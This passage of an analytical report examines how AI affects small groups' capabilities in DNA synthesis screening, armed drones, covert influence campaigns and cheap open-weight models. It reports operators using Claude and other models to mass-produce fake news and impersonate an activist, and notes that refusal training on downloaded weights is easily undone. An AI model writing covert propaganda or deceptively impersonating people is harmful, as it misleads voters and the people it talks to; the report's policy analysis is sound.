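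The team privately told the suppliers and the software developers before publishing, and the developers patched their programs. The patched programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to work. They still missed about 3 per cent, but the researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Using a redesigned protein would also take more skill than ordering a known one, so this is a greater worry with trained groups than with novices.

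The more ordinary weakness is that some suppliers screen badly or not at all. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. The pieces were harmless by themselves. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory raise a similar problem, because there may be no supplier to check each order. In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon proposes also screening the people who seek access to advanced synthesis tools.

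### Who has to screen

Careful screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can undercut the others. A legal requirement to screen would remove that advantage, but governments have been slow to impose one.

Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require companies selling synthetic DNA of concern to screen orders and customers. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

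The United States first issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 again called for suppliers to federally funded institutions to screen orders. More than a year later, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's account of five worrying uses of Claude by scientists, still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American safeguards.

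Tying the rule to research grants lets a government impose it without passing a new law. The rule covers universities well, but a small group that pays for its own DNA would avoid screening unless its supplier chose to screen every customer.

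## Armed drones in the hands of non-state groups

Almost anyone with a credit card can now buy a small drone. Only a few militaries could once attack remotely from the air. The United States first used drones on the battlefield in 2001, and over the next 20 years more than 100 militaries flew armed or unarmed ones, as Kreps noted for Brookings. Insurgents and drug cartels followed, mostly with cheap commercial drones. AI has contributed little to this spread so far.

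### State suppliers and shop-bought drones

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, made the first recorded armed drone attack by a non-state group in 2006, with Iranian support. Israeli jets shot down all three drones. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, found no other such attack until 2014.

Islamic State then showed that a group could use armed drones without a sponsor. It turned commercial quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, into light bombers. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that the group also used them to scout a Syrian air base before capturing it in 2014, to direct artillery and to film propaganda. An American general quoted in Braun's *Miniature Menace* recalled that about 70 drones flew against Iraqi forces in one 24-hour period in early 2017. The troops could respond only with small arms.

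The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, developed long-range drones with Iranian help and have attacked Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Haugstvedt attributes 431 attacks to them up to the end of 2023, compared with 257 for Islamic State. Groups tied to Iran carried out 54 per cent of the attacks in the data. Much of the record therefore shows a state arming its allies rather than groups gaining the capability without such help. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* found that only Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis had military-type drones, but counted 40 groups with drones when it included commercial ones.

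Some groups with state backing also use commercial drones. Hamas, which Iran backs, used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are now helping two Somali groups develop their own drones.

The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg rebel group in Mali, shows how fast a group can learn to use armed drones. The coalition it grew out of made its first drone strike in July 2024. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) reports that by September 2025 the FLA had hit a control centre for the Malian army's much larger drones. On 11 March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system shot down most of the first wave but failed against the second. The FLA modifies commercially available drones, but it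 may not be entirely self-taught. Mali has accused Ukraine of helping the rebels, which Ukraine denies.

### How many attacks?

The 440 attacks that Brookings cited in 2021 came from a study of open sources by Haugstvedt and Jan Otto Jacobsen, *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (2020). Nearly all took place between August 2016 and March 2020, and all but seven were in the Middle East and North Africa. Haugstvedt later updated the count to 1,122 attacks by the end of 2023, which was the worst year up to then. Comparing the two totals may slightly overstate the growth, because the data collection at first left out incidents known only from social media.

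Later figures come from sources that count different things. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counts groups. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a count by NCITE, an American research centre on terrorism. ACLED also supplied the Colombian figures in The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

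| Source | Place and period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* | World, to early 2020 | 440 | Attacks with armed drones, from open sources and databases |
| Haugstvedt | World, 2006–2023 | 1,122 | The same, including attacks that defenders intercepted |
| ACLED | World, five years to 2025 | 469 | Groups that used drones in an attack at least once, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 |
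| Small Wars Journal | Mexico, 2021–2025 | 221 | Incidents blamed on cartels or other criminals |
| The Guardian | Colombia, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 1, 38 and 149 | Attacks recorded by ACLED |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Seven African countries, September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 | Drone incidents involving armed groups |

These counts of drone attacks differ too much to be added together or treated as a single trend. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 attacks in 2025, more than twice ACLED's figure. Part of the gap may be due to method. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) explains that several strikes on one place in one day count as a single event, and that strikes during a battle count as part of the battle. Haugstvedt included only 22 Mexican attacks up to 2023, because official statements claimed many more but gave no details to verify. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026),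 from the Tijuana weekly Semanario ZETA, puts the Mexican total above a thousand. Still, every count for Colombia shows a steep rise.

Most attacks kill few people. Haugstvedt found 494 deaths in the 623 attacks with a known toll, or 0.79 per attack. Two attacks that also used missiles account for at least 200 of those deaths. Excluding those two attacks, the average is below 0.5. In Mexico, 27 of the 221 incidents killed someone.

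### Plots by small groups

The organisations described so far have large memberships, and several hold territory, so none is a small group in the sense used here. The record for small groups consists largely of arrests. Paterson and Khalil list a British doctoral student who built a drone for Islamic State with a 3D printer, an Arizona teenager who planned to attack a Pride parade, and a man who wanted to destroy a power station in Nashville. In 2018, however, attackers linked to Venezuelan military defectors flew two armed drones near President Nicolás Maduro but failed to kill him.

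The shortage of successful attacks probably reflects real obstacles, because a successful attack would be noticed even if police had missed the plot. Drones are easy to buy, but a plotter also needs explosives, which are harder to get, and has to obtain them and practise without being noticed. Small groups have had more success with unarmed drones. The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used one beforehand to survey his targets.

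### What AI adds

The pilot of a small armed drone usually watches video from its camera and steers by radio. AI could take over parts of that work.

AI can help a drone navigate when a jammer drowns out its radio link or the satellite signals that tell it where it is. Software on board can keep the drone on course using its camera, and drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine increasingly navigate this way. Armed groups have found a simpler solution that doesn't require AI, the fibre-optic drone, which Russia deployed first. It trails a thin cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. The FLA has reportedly had such drones since July 2025, and the Jalisco cartel in Mexico has experimented with them.

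Another task for drone software is recognising targets. FLA videos show operators adjusting a "lock" on a target as it moves for cover, which may mean they have some tracking software, though Lyammouri and Milnes treat the videos as evidence of skilled pilots. There is still no well-documented case of an armed group's drone choosing its own target. In a research review in CTC Sentinel (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage lists the use of open-weight models for targeted violence as a prediction, while extremists' documented uses of AI are mostly propaganda.

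AI could also let one person control many drones. News reports called the attack at Gao a swarm, and Lyammouri and Milnes use the word for any large coordinated launch. But they note that it does not meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky* describes such swarms as a future threat.

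In 2022 Brookings' *Cascading chaos* observed that drones were spreading and "did not need AI", but predicted that AI would make attacks more efficient and lethal. For non-state groups, that is still mostly a prediction. The barriers that fell were cost and piloting skill, because manufacturers made cheap aircraft that are easy to fly.

### Fishman's case for worrying about small attacks

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, thinks the prediction will come true within a few years. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that an army has reasons to hesitate over a weapon that picks its own targets: it may hit the wrong thing, an expensive system may fail in its mission, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. Terrorists have less reason to hesitate, because they have often accepted imprecise weapons and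 attacked poorly protected places.

A terrorist group therefore doesn't need a frontier model. Some attackers could make do with a modest open model that runs on the drone and can sort vehicles by size, or people by crude visible features, even though most armies would find it useless. The group could also retrain the model without any company monitoring the process.

Fishman also argues that AI would matter if it let less skilled and less committed people carry out limited attacks from a distance, even if each attack killed only a few people. AI companies worry most about mass killing, especially with biological weapons, but terrorists often want a limited attack on a chosen target that they hope will have a large political effect.

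Fishman declares a commercial interest as co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies. His recommendation that companies hosting open models should build teams to track abuse is close to what Cinder sells. This does not make his argument wrong, and he also recommends measures that would earn Cinder nothing, such as physical barriers around likely targets.

The two halves of the argument are less consistent than they first appear. A group that wants to send a political message by killing a particular official cares a great deal about hitting the right person, and Fishman himself says that many groups calibrate their violence carefully. Crude recognition suits an attacker willing to attack any member of a hated category, which is a real but narrower danger.

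The record also suggests that most drone users have been more selective about targets than his argument assumes. Haugstvedt classed 58 per cent of targets as hard, meaning guarded or otherwise unlikely to hold unprepared civilians, and about half of all attacks targeted the military. But these drone users are mostly insurgents at war, and a domestic terrorist might choose different targets. Mexican cartels already attack civilians and private property far more often than groups such as Islamic State do, according to Small Wars Journal.

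A modest model is also usually less reliable than a person watching a video feed at picking out a target, so an attacker gains little from autonomy when the radio link works. The link usually works in the Sahel, where Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents. They think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of capability, holds the groups back.

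Autonomy would help more against a defended target. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, a site with integrated defences stops about 90 per cent of standard drones but only 51 per cent of fibre-optic ones, which give off no radio signal to detect or jam. A drone that steered itself in radio silence should have much the same advantage, and it would have no cable leading back to a pilot. Although these figures come from a simulation rather than the field, they suggest that Fishman's forecast is most plausible for an attacker who faces jamming, wants to be far away when the drone strikes, or has too few pilots.

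### Rules for drones, and drones outside the rules

Most drone rules apply to the manufacturer or the honest owner, so someone who assembles a drone from parts can ignore many of them. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Measure | How it works | Against a self-built drone |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and remote identification | The drone broadcasts its identity and position | Only indirectly, since a silent drone looks suspicious |
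| Manufacturer's flight limits | Software keeps the drone out of restricted areas | No |
| Parts controls | Sellers or platforms restrict components and designs | Partly, if the builder needs something rare |
| Legal authority to stop drones | Police may jam, seize or shoot them down | Yes, if they have equipment that works on it |
| Protection of likely targets | Barriers, detectors and trained staff | Yes |

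The United States requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifying signal, and the European Union and Japan have similar rules. Paterson and Khalil argue that if nearly all lawful drones identify themselves, guards can treat an unidentified one near a sensitive site as potentially hostile. This does not stop the drone, but it saves time. Guards would benefit from this help, since drones intruded about 350 times at about 100 American military installations in 2024, and investigators could not identify the operators.

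Manufacturers choose whether to build flight limits into their drones' software. Kreps recommended such limits in 2021, but in November 2025 the Chinese company DJI, which has about 70 per cent of the world consumer drone market, announced that it would replace its hard limits with warnings that users can ignore. Paterson and Khalil want governments to make flight limits a condition of sale. Even if governments did so, users could disable the limits, and home-made drones would still lack them.

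Controls on drone parts are attractive because armed groups need a steady supply. Small Wars Journal reports that cartels treat drones as commodities, and that NCITE's researchers are therefore looking for the points where cartels depend on commercial markets, logistics and technical expertise. If Lyammouri and Milnes are right about the shortage of drones in the Sahel, restricting supply there could reduce attacks. It would do much less against a lone attacker, who needs only one drone. Most parts also have innocent uses, so sellers can't screen orders for dangerous items the way DNA suppliers can screen for dangerous sequences. Paterson and Khalil propose a narrower measure, a list of banned designs for 3D-printed components that file-sharing sites and printers could block. Against a small group, controlling explosives is probably more useful, as it was with dynamite, because it applies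 however the attacker obtained the drone.

Stopping a drone in flight requires legal permission and equipment. The American Safer Skies Act of December 2025 gave state and local police new powers to protect certain sites from drones, and Britain had expanded police powers in 2021. Australia still prohibits jammers, with narrow exemptions. Jamming the control link does not work on a drone that is controlled by cable or steers itself, and shooting a drone down over a crowd may injure people in the crowd.

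Protecting the target works no matter who built the drone or what steers it. In the Sahel simulation, integrated defences cut expected losses by 48 to 89 per cent, depending on the type of site. Giving soldiers smoke grenades and the training to use them cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 per cent at a small fraction of the cost. But each counter-drone system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, so a city can protect a stadium on match day but not every street market.

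## Influence campaigns run by a few people

Kreps, writing for Brookings in 2021, thought AI was opening three capabilities to small groups: drones, cyberattacks and online influence campaigns. An influence campaign is an effort to change what people believe or how they vote while hiding who is behind it. One person with a language model can now produce as much material as an office full of writers, but there is far less evidence that the material changes many minds.

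### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, ran the best-known influence campaign from before language models. Its employees posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, it employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. By July 2016, more than 80 employees worked on the "translator project", which targeted the United States. WBEZ's *Mueller Indictment of Russian Operatives Details Playbook of Information Warfare* (2018) also lists a data analysis department and reports that the overall budget exceeded $1.25 million a month by September 2016. That budget also paid for work aimed at other countries, so the American campaign cost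 less.

Language models now do much of this work. The examples in the table come from campaigns that Anthropic found among its own users, except the cartoons, which come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The last column is a judgement.

| Job at the agency | What AI did in a recent campaign | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing posts | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 for one operator in Kenya | Choose the message |
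| Working in foreign languages | Produced articles in about 20 languages for a French firm | Notice mistakes, if anyone can read the language |
| Graphics | Drew political cartoons | Very little |
| Data analysis | Profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies | Obtain the data |
| IT | Built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Obtain accounts and keep them open |
| Search-engine optimisation | Wrote articles designed to raise a site's ranking | Wait for the ranking to rise |
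| Managing staff | Drafted contracts and scored employees' articles for a Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Find the staff and pay them |

Some of the agency's work is harder to automate. It sent two people to the United States in 2014 to gather information, and it used fake identities to pay real Americans who took part in rallies.

### One operator, 29 accounts

The smallest campaigns in Anthropic's misuse report had a single operator. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to invent news in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Each run of the program produced 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of images for another AI model to draw. The operator made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories for livestreams aimed at villagers who read little. The operator wrote that "no one knows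 the news is fake". Another operator, in Kenya, praised a government minister in tweets meant to look spontaneous, and used the same template to advertise shops.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a small French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

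Nobody has published what the campaign cost, but generating its 8,913 articles would have cost about $200, assuming 1,500 tokens per article and an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens. A person writing five articles every working day would need nearly eight years to write that many.

In these cases, AI reduced the labour needed to run a campaign. A state-linked Russian website provides independent evidence of the same change. Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University reported in 2025 that the site published more after it adopted AI, and that readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

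### Few real readers

Anthropic and OpenAI grade a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the campaign stayed within one community on one platform. Higher categories mean it spread to other platforms, to real audiences, to the mainstream press and eventually to public figures or policy. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One and the French sites in Category Two, with little engagement from real people. The Bangladeshi videos reached Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no sign of a wider audience.

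These grades may be too low for the field as a whole. An AI company sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, often bans the account before the campaign can build an audience, and then has to rely on other people's data to learn what happened. It also never sees operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Such operators have not obviously done better, though. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run fake accounts that commented on Israeli politics. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the company bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational. A co-founder described the work as defensive research and said the agents' attempts to boost engagement were not very successful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise found that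 AI had given influence campaigns no "breakthrough capabilities".

Influence campaigns can mislead the clients who buy them as well as voters. An Istanbul company built the Malaysian platform and advertised it as "military-grade". Its users could set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million. A client who sees that number on a dashboard may think the campaign is working, even if no voter has read anything.

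Money did not solve this problem before AI agents arrived. Ynet's *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report* says that the Israeli firm Stoic ran a campaign aimed at American lawmakers in 2024 that cost about $2 million. The ministry said to have paid for it denies involvement. Arab News' *Israel ran secret influence campaign targeting US lawmakers* (2024) reports that the campaign's accounts had gathered about 40,000 followers, many of them apparently bots, which works out to about $50 per follower.

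The campaigns that reached more people relied on audiences that others had already built. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes an Iranian operation, apparently run for hire, that invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles with small news outlets and community blogs. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson, told NPR that AI made the writing read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish it, which would have been much harder a few years ago.

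A Russian operation relied less on AI, with AI-made fakes a minority of the work, yet OpenAI considers it the widest-reaching operation it has found. The operatives say they impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The same operatives ran a fake research centre that relied mostly on real researchers, who seem not to have known whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

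States keep their advantage here. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic could put material on an FM radio station every day, which a lone operator could not do even with a better model. States also still spend heavily on staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI called a Chinese police effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

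### Persuasion in experiments and in the field

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) separates the making of propaganda from its effect, and considers the effect an open question. Experiments and field studies have produced very different results.

AI persuades people quite well in experiments. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed 8,221 Americans either no article, a real piece of foreign propaganda, or a version written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Of those shown no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim. The real article raised this to 47.4 per cent and GPT-3's to 43.5 per cent.

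AI models seem to persuade people more through conversation than through a short written message. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinion by about nine points on a 100-point scale, and chatting was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message by the same model. Over a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade helped more than tailoring its arguments to the individual, and the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

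Attitudes towards candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects were closer to ten points in Canada and Poland.

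The field evidence on the Internet Research Agency shows nothing comparable. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen the agency's posts over two years, but that the posts made up only about one in 23,000 items in users' news feeds. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 Americans to what appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and strong Republicans saw the most. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) studied 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017 and found no substantial effect from interacting with the agency's accounts over a month.

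Neither study could detect a very small effect, and neither covered Facebook or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. Still, their results differ greatly from those of the experiments, and attention probably explains most of the difference. Researchers pay participants to read an article or talk to a model for several minutes, whereas a fake account has to interest a stranger who is scrolling past. In an election, people also hear from the other side. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and found that its average effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections was about zero.

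### Why cheaper content may change little

Suppose a campaign spends 60 per cent of its budget on writing and 40 per cent on distribution. If AI makes the writing free and the campaign moves all the money to distribution, its reach grows by a factor of at most 2.5. The gain is probably smaller, because the easiest people to reach are often those who already agree.

Even a small effect could decide a close election. In 2016 about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the presidency, so fewer than 40,000 people switching sides in the right places would have reversed the result. A campaign would need almost 40 million readers to achieve this if one in 1,000 switched, which is more than the three states' whole population, or about four million if one in 100 did. Nobody knows the real rate for a covert campaign, but a small group would need far fewer readers in local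 elections and party primaries, which can be decided by a few hundred votes.

AI agents might also change the rate. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe groups of AI personas that remember earlier conversations, coordinate with one another and adjust to what works. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular without having to win an argument, and it could hold thousands of conversations like those that proved persuasive in experiments.

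Small groups can already use AI to run parts of an influence campaign. Anthropic found people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group using Claude to impersonate a real activist on Telegram. Claude analysed roughly 8,400 of the activist's posts, then held live political conversations with contacts who apparently did not know about the impersonation. The group profiled only dozens of people, and there is no measure of whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich had earlier tested undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. A draft of their results reported that the accounts succeeded at three to six times the human rate, but the researchers dropped plans to publish after users objected to the deception. The forum was also an unusually favourable setting for persuasion because people there had asked to have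 their views challenged.

The volume of published text may matter more when AI models process it before it reaches people. The marketing company Piro scores web pages by how much they shape AI models' answers, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. A site with hardly any visitors could still reach people if a chatbot repeats its content. How often this works is unknown.

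### Removal, labels, disclosure and verification

AI companies close accounts used to prepare material for influence campaigns. Platforms mostly remove the campaigns for how their accounts behave, such as hiding who runs them or coordinating their posts. Judging behaviour lets a platform act without deciding which political opinions are true. But real campaigners also coordinate, and fake accounts mix with them. In 2018 Facebook deleted an event page for a protest in Washington because a fake account had helped create it, and the local activists organising the protest lost the page.

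Labels leave the post up and tell readers that AI made it. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It applies a similar rule to AI-written text on matters of public interest, with exceptions for text that a person has reviewed. A covert operator will ignore the rule, so the burden falls mainly on honest users. Labels can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. A compulsory label may also spoil satire. A federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes in 2024, noting that the disclaimer it required would have filled the screen of the parody video in the case.

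Disclosure rules reveal the client instead. American law requires those who do political or publicity work for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* drew on such filings to report that Israel had a multimillion-dollar contract with the consultancy Clock Tower X, which used scores of subcontracted staff and set up at least 11 front websites. The rule works on firms with something to lose, but does nothing about the Bangladeshi operator or anyone else who works abroad or for no foreign client. It can also burden charities and journalists who receive foreign funding, and Russia has cited the American law to defend its own much harsher one, which it uses against critics.

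Text is now nearly free to produce but working accounts are not, so verification is the most direct way to strengthen the barrier that remains. It can mean checking a user's identity or only showing where an account seems to be, as X does. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a network of more than 400 accounts that sided with the chip company Nvidia. X listed about 80 per cent of them as American, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location might be wrong. The warning helped investigators, though it would also appear for a dissident who connects through the same kind of privacy service.

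Identity checks would stop more fake accounts but restrict users' freedom more. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the rule down as a violation of free speech. A platform could instead check that each account belongs to a different person without recording who that person is, but campaign operators could still rent accounts from real people.

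## Cheap and open models, and laws that apply above a size threshold

Anthropic could close the accounts of the propagandists in Bangladesh and Kenya, but no company can cut off an operator who runs an open-weight model at home. Large companies pay to train these models, and small groups can then use them for little more than the cost of renting a few chips. Most laws on advanced AI apply to developers based on how much computing power they use or how much money they make, so they cover the large companies but seldom those who later use the models.

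### What it costs to make a model and to run one

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The companies at the frontier therefore spend sums that no small group could raise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes on serving customers rather than training.

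All this work produces a file of weights (the trained parameters). Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A server with eight large GPUs has enough memory to run a model of that size. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Eric Lu's factoring estimate, the server would cost $28 an hour.

Paying someone else to run the model can be cheaper still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attempt simulated break-ins, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

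### How a capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress means finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

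Hardware also gets cheaper, though more slowly. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of AI chip computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training one standard image classifier from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

A developer can also use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a better, larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Because the teacher has to be trained first, distillation is a poor way to overtake the leading developers, though it works well for catching up with them.

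Compression makes a finished model smaller, most often by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The compressed model usually loses a little accuracy. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

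Agent software gets more out of a model without changing it, as ARTEX does with cheap DeepSeek models. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Firefox has over 200 million users. Researchers ran the test, so it is better evidence of how cheap the labour has become than of what a novice could do.

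When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without training their own, and without most of its safeguards. AISI explains that a company running its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options for any copy that others download. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

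### Catching up and moving ahead

Cheaper training helps the richest companies as well as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple formula, in which *i* is the money a developer spends on computing and *p* is the performance of the resulting model:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ turns money into computation, and *f*ₐ turns computation into performance. Both improve over time, so the money needed to reach a given level of performance falls and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance achievable with a fixed budget also rises, which they call the performance effect.

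Suppose a capability takes $1 billion to reach today, and such costs fall tenfold every year. A developer with $10 million will reach it in two years. By then, a company that still has $1 billion to spend can train a model that would have cost $100 billion with today's methods. The smaller developer will have matched what the leader could do two years earlier, but will still be behind.

New dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the companies that spend the most, and spread to others later. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies have tended to raise their spending faster than others and to keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead.

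Having a better model matters less when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Writing fake comments may be similar, because a model that already passes for human gains little from being more capable. A better model matters more in computer security, where it may let a defender find a fault before an attacker does. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it would help defenders as much in biology, which may greatly favour the attacker.

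### $3.7 million or $463

How fast training costs fall is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies these estimates to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming the price of computing stays fixed. The middle row uses the best guess of Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI.

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years | After three years |
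|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $463 |

At the low rate, only a well-funded company could afford to repeat the run after three years, whereas at the high rate a teenager could. If chip performance per dollar also kept doubling every two years, the cost at the low rate would fall further, to about $1.3 million.

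The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The factor of 3 comes from a study of 2012 to 2023 that counted only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The factor of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages, where much recent progress has happened. It also measures how little compute followers need to repeat what others have done, and followers can distil the leaders' models, which means training their own models on the leaders' outputs.

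The higher figure also depends heavily on how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combined its separate trend lines for each level of capability. Weighting the lines by the analyst's own judgement gave 60, while taking the median gave 16. The analyst's forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. MIRI also employs Barnett and favours halting the development of more advanced AI. Its estimate of 60 is best read as the top of a range, though MIRI's position does not make it wrong.

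The data are poor too. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Ho mentions one trend line that implied an improvement of 30,000 times a year. Ho's own 80 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and Ho warns that this is a rough personal judgment that might easily change.

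One possible explanation for the fast estimates is that some improvements work better the more computation a developer uses. In one set of experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, someone training a small model benefits less than the table suggests. The table also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so training one of today's frontier models in 2029 would probably cost more than $463. But most small groups won't train a model if they can download one.

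### How far behind are the open models?

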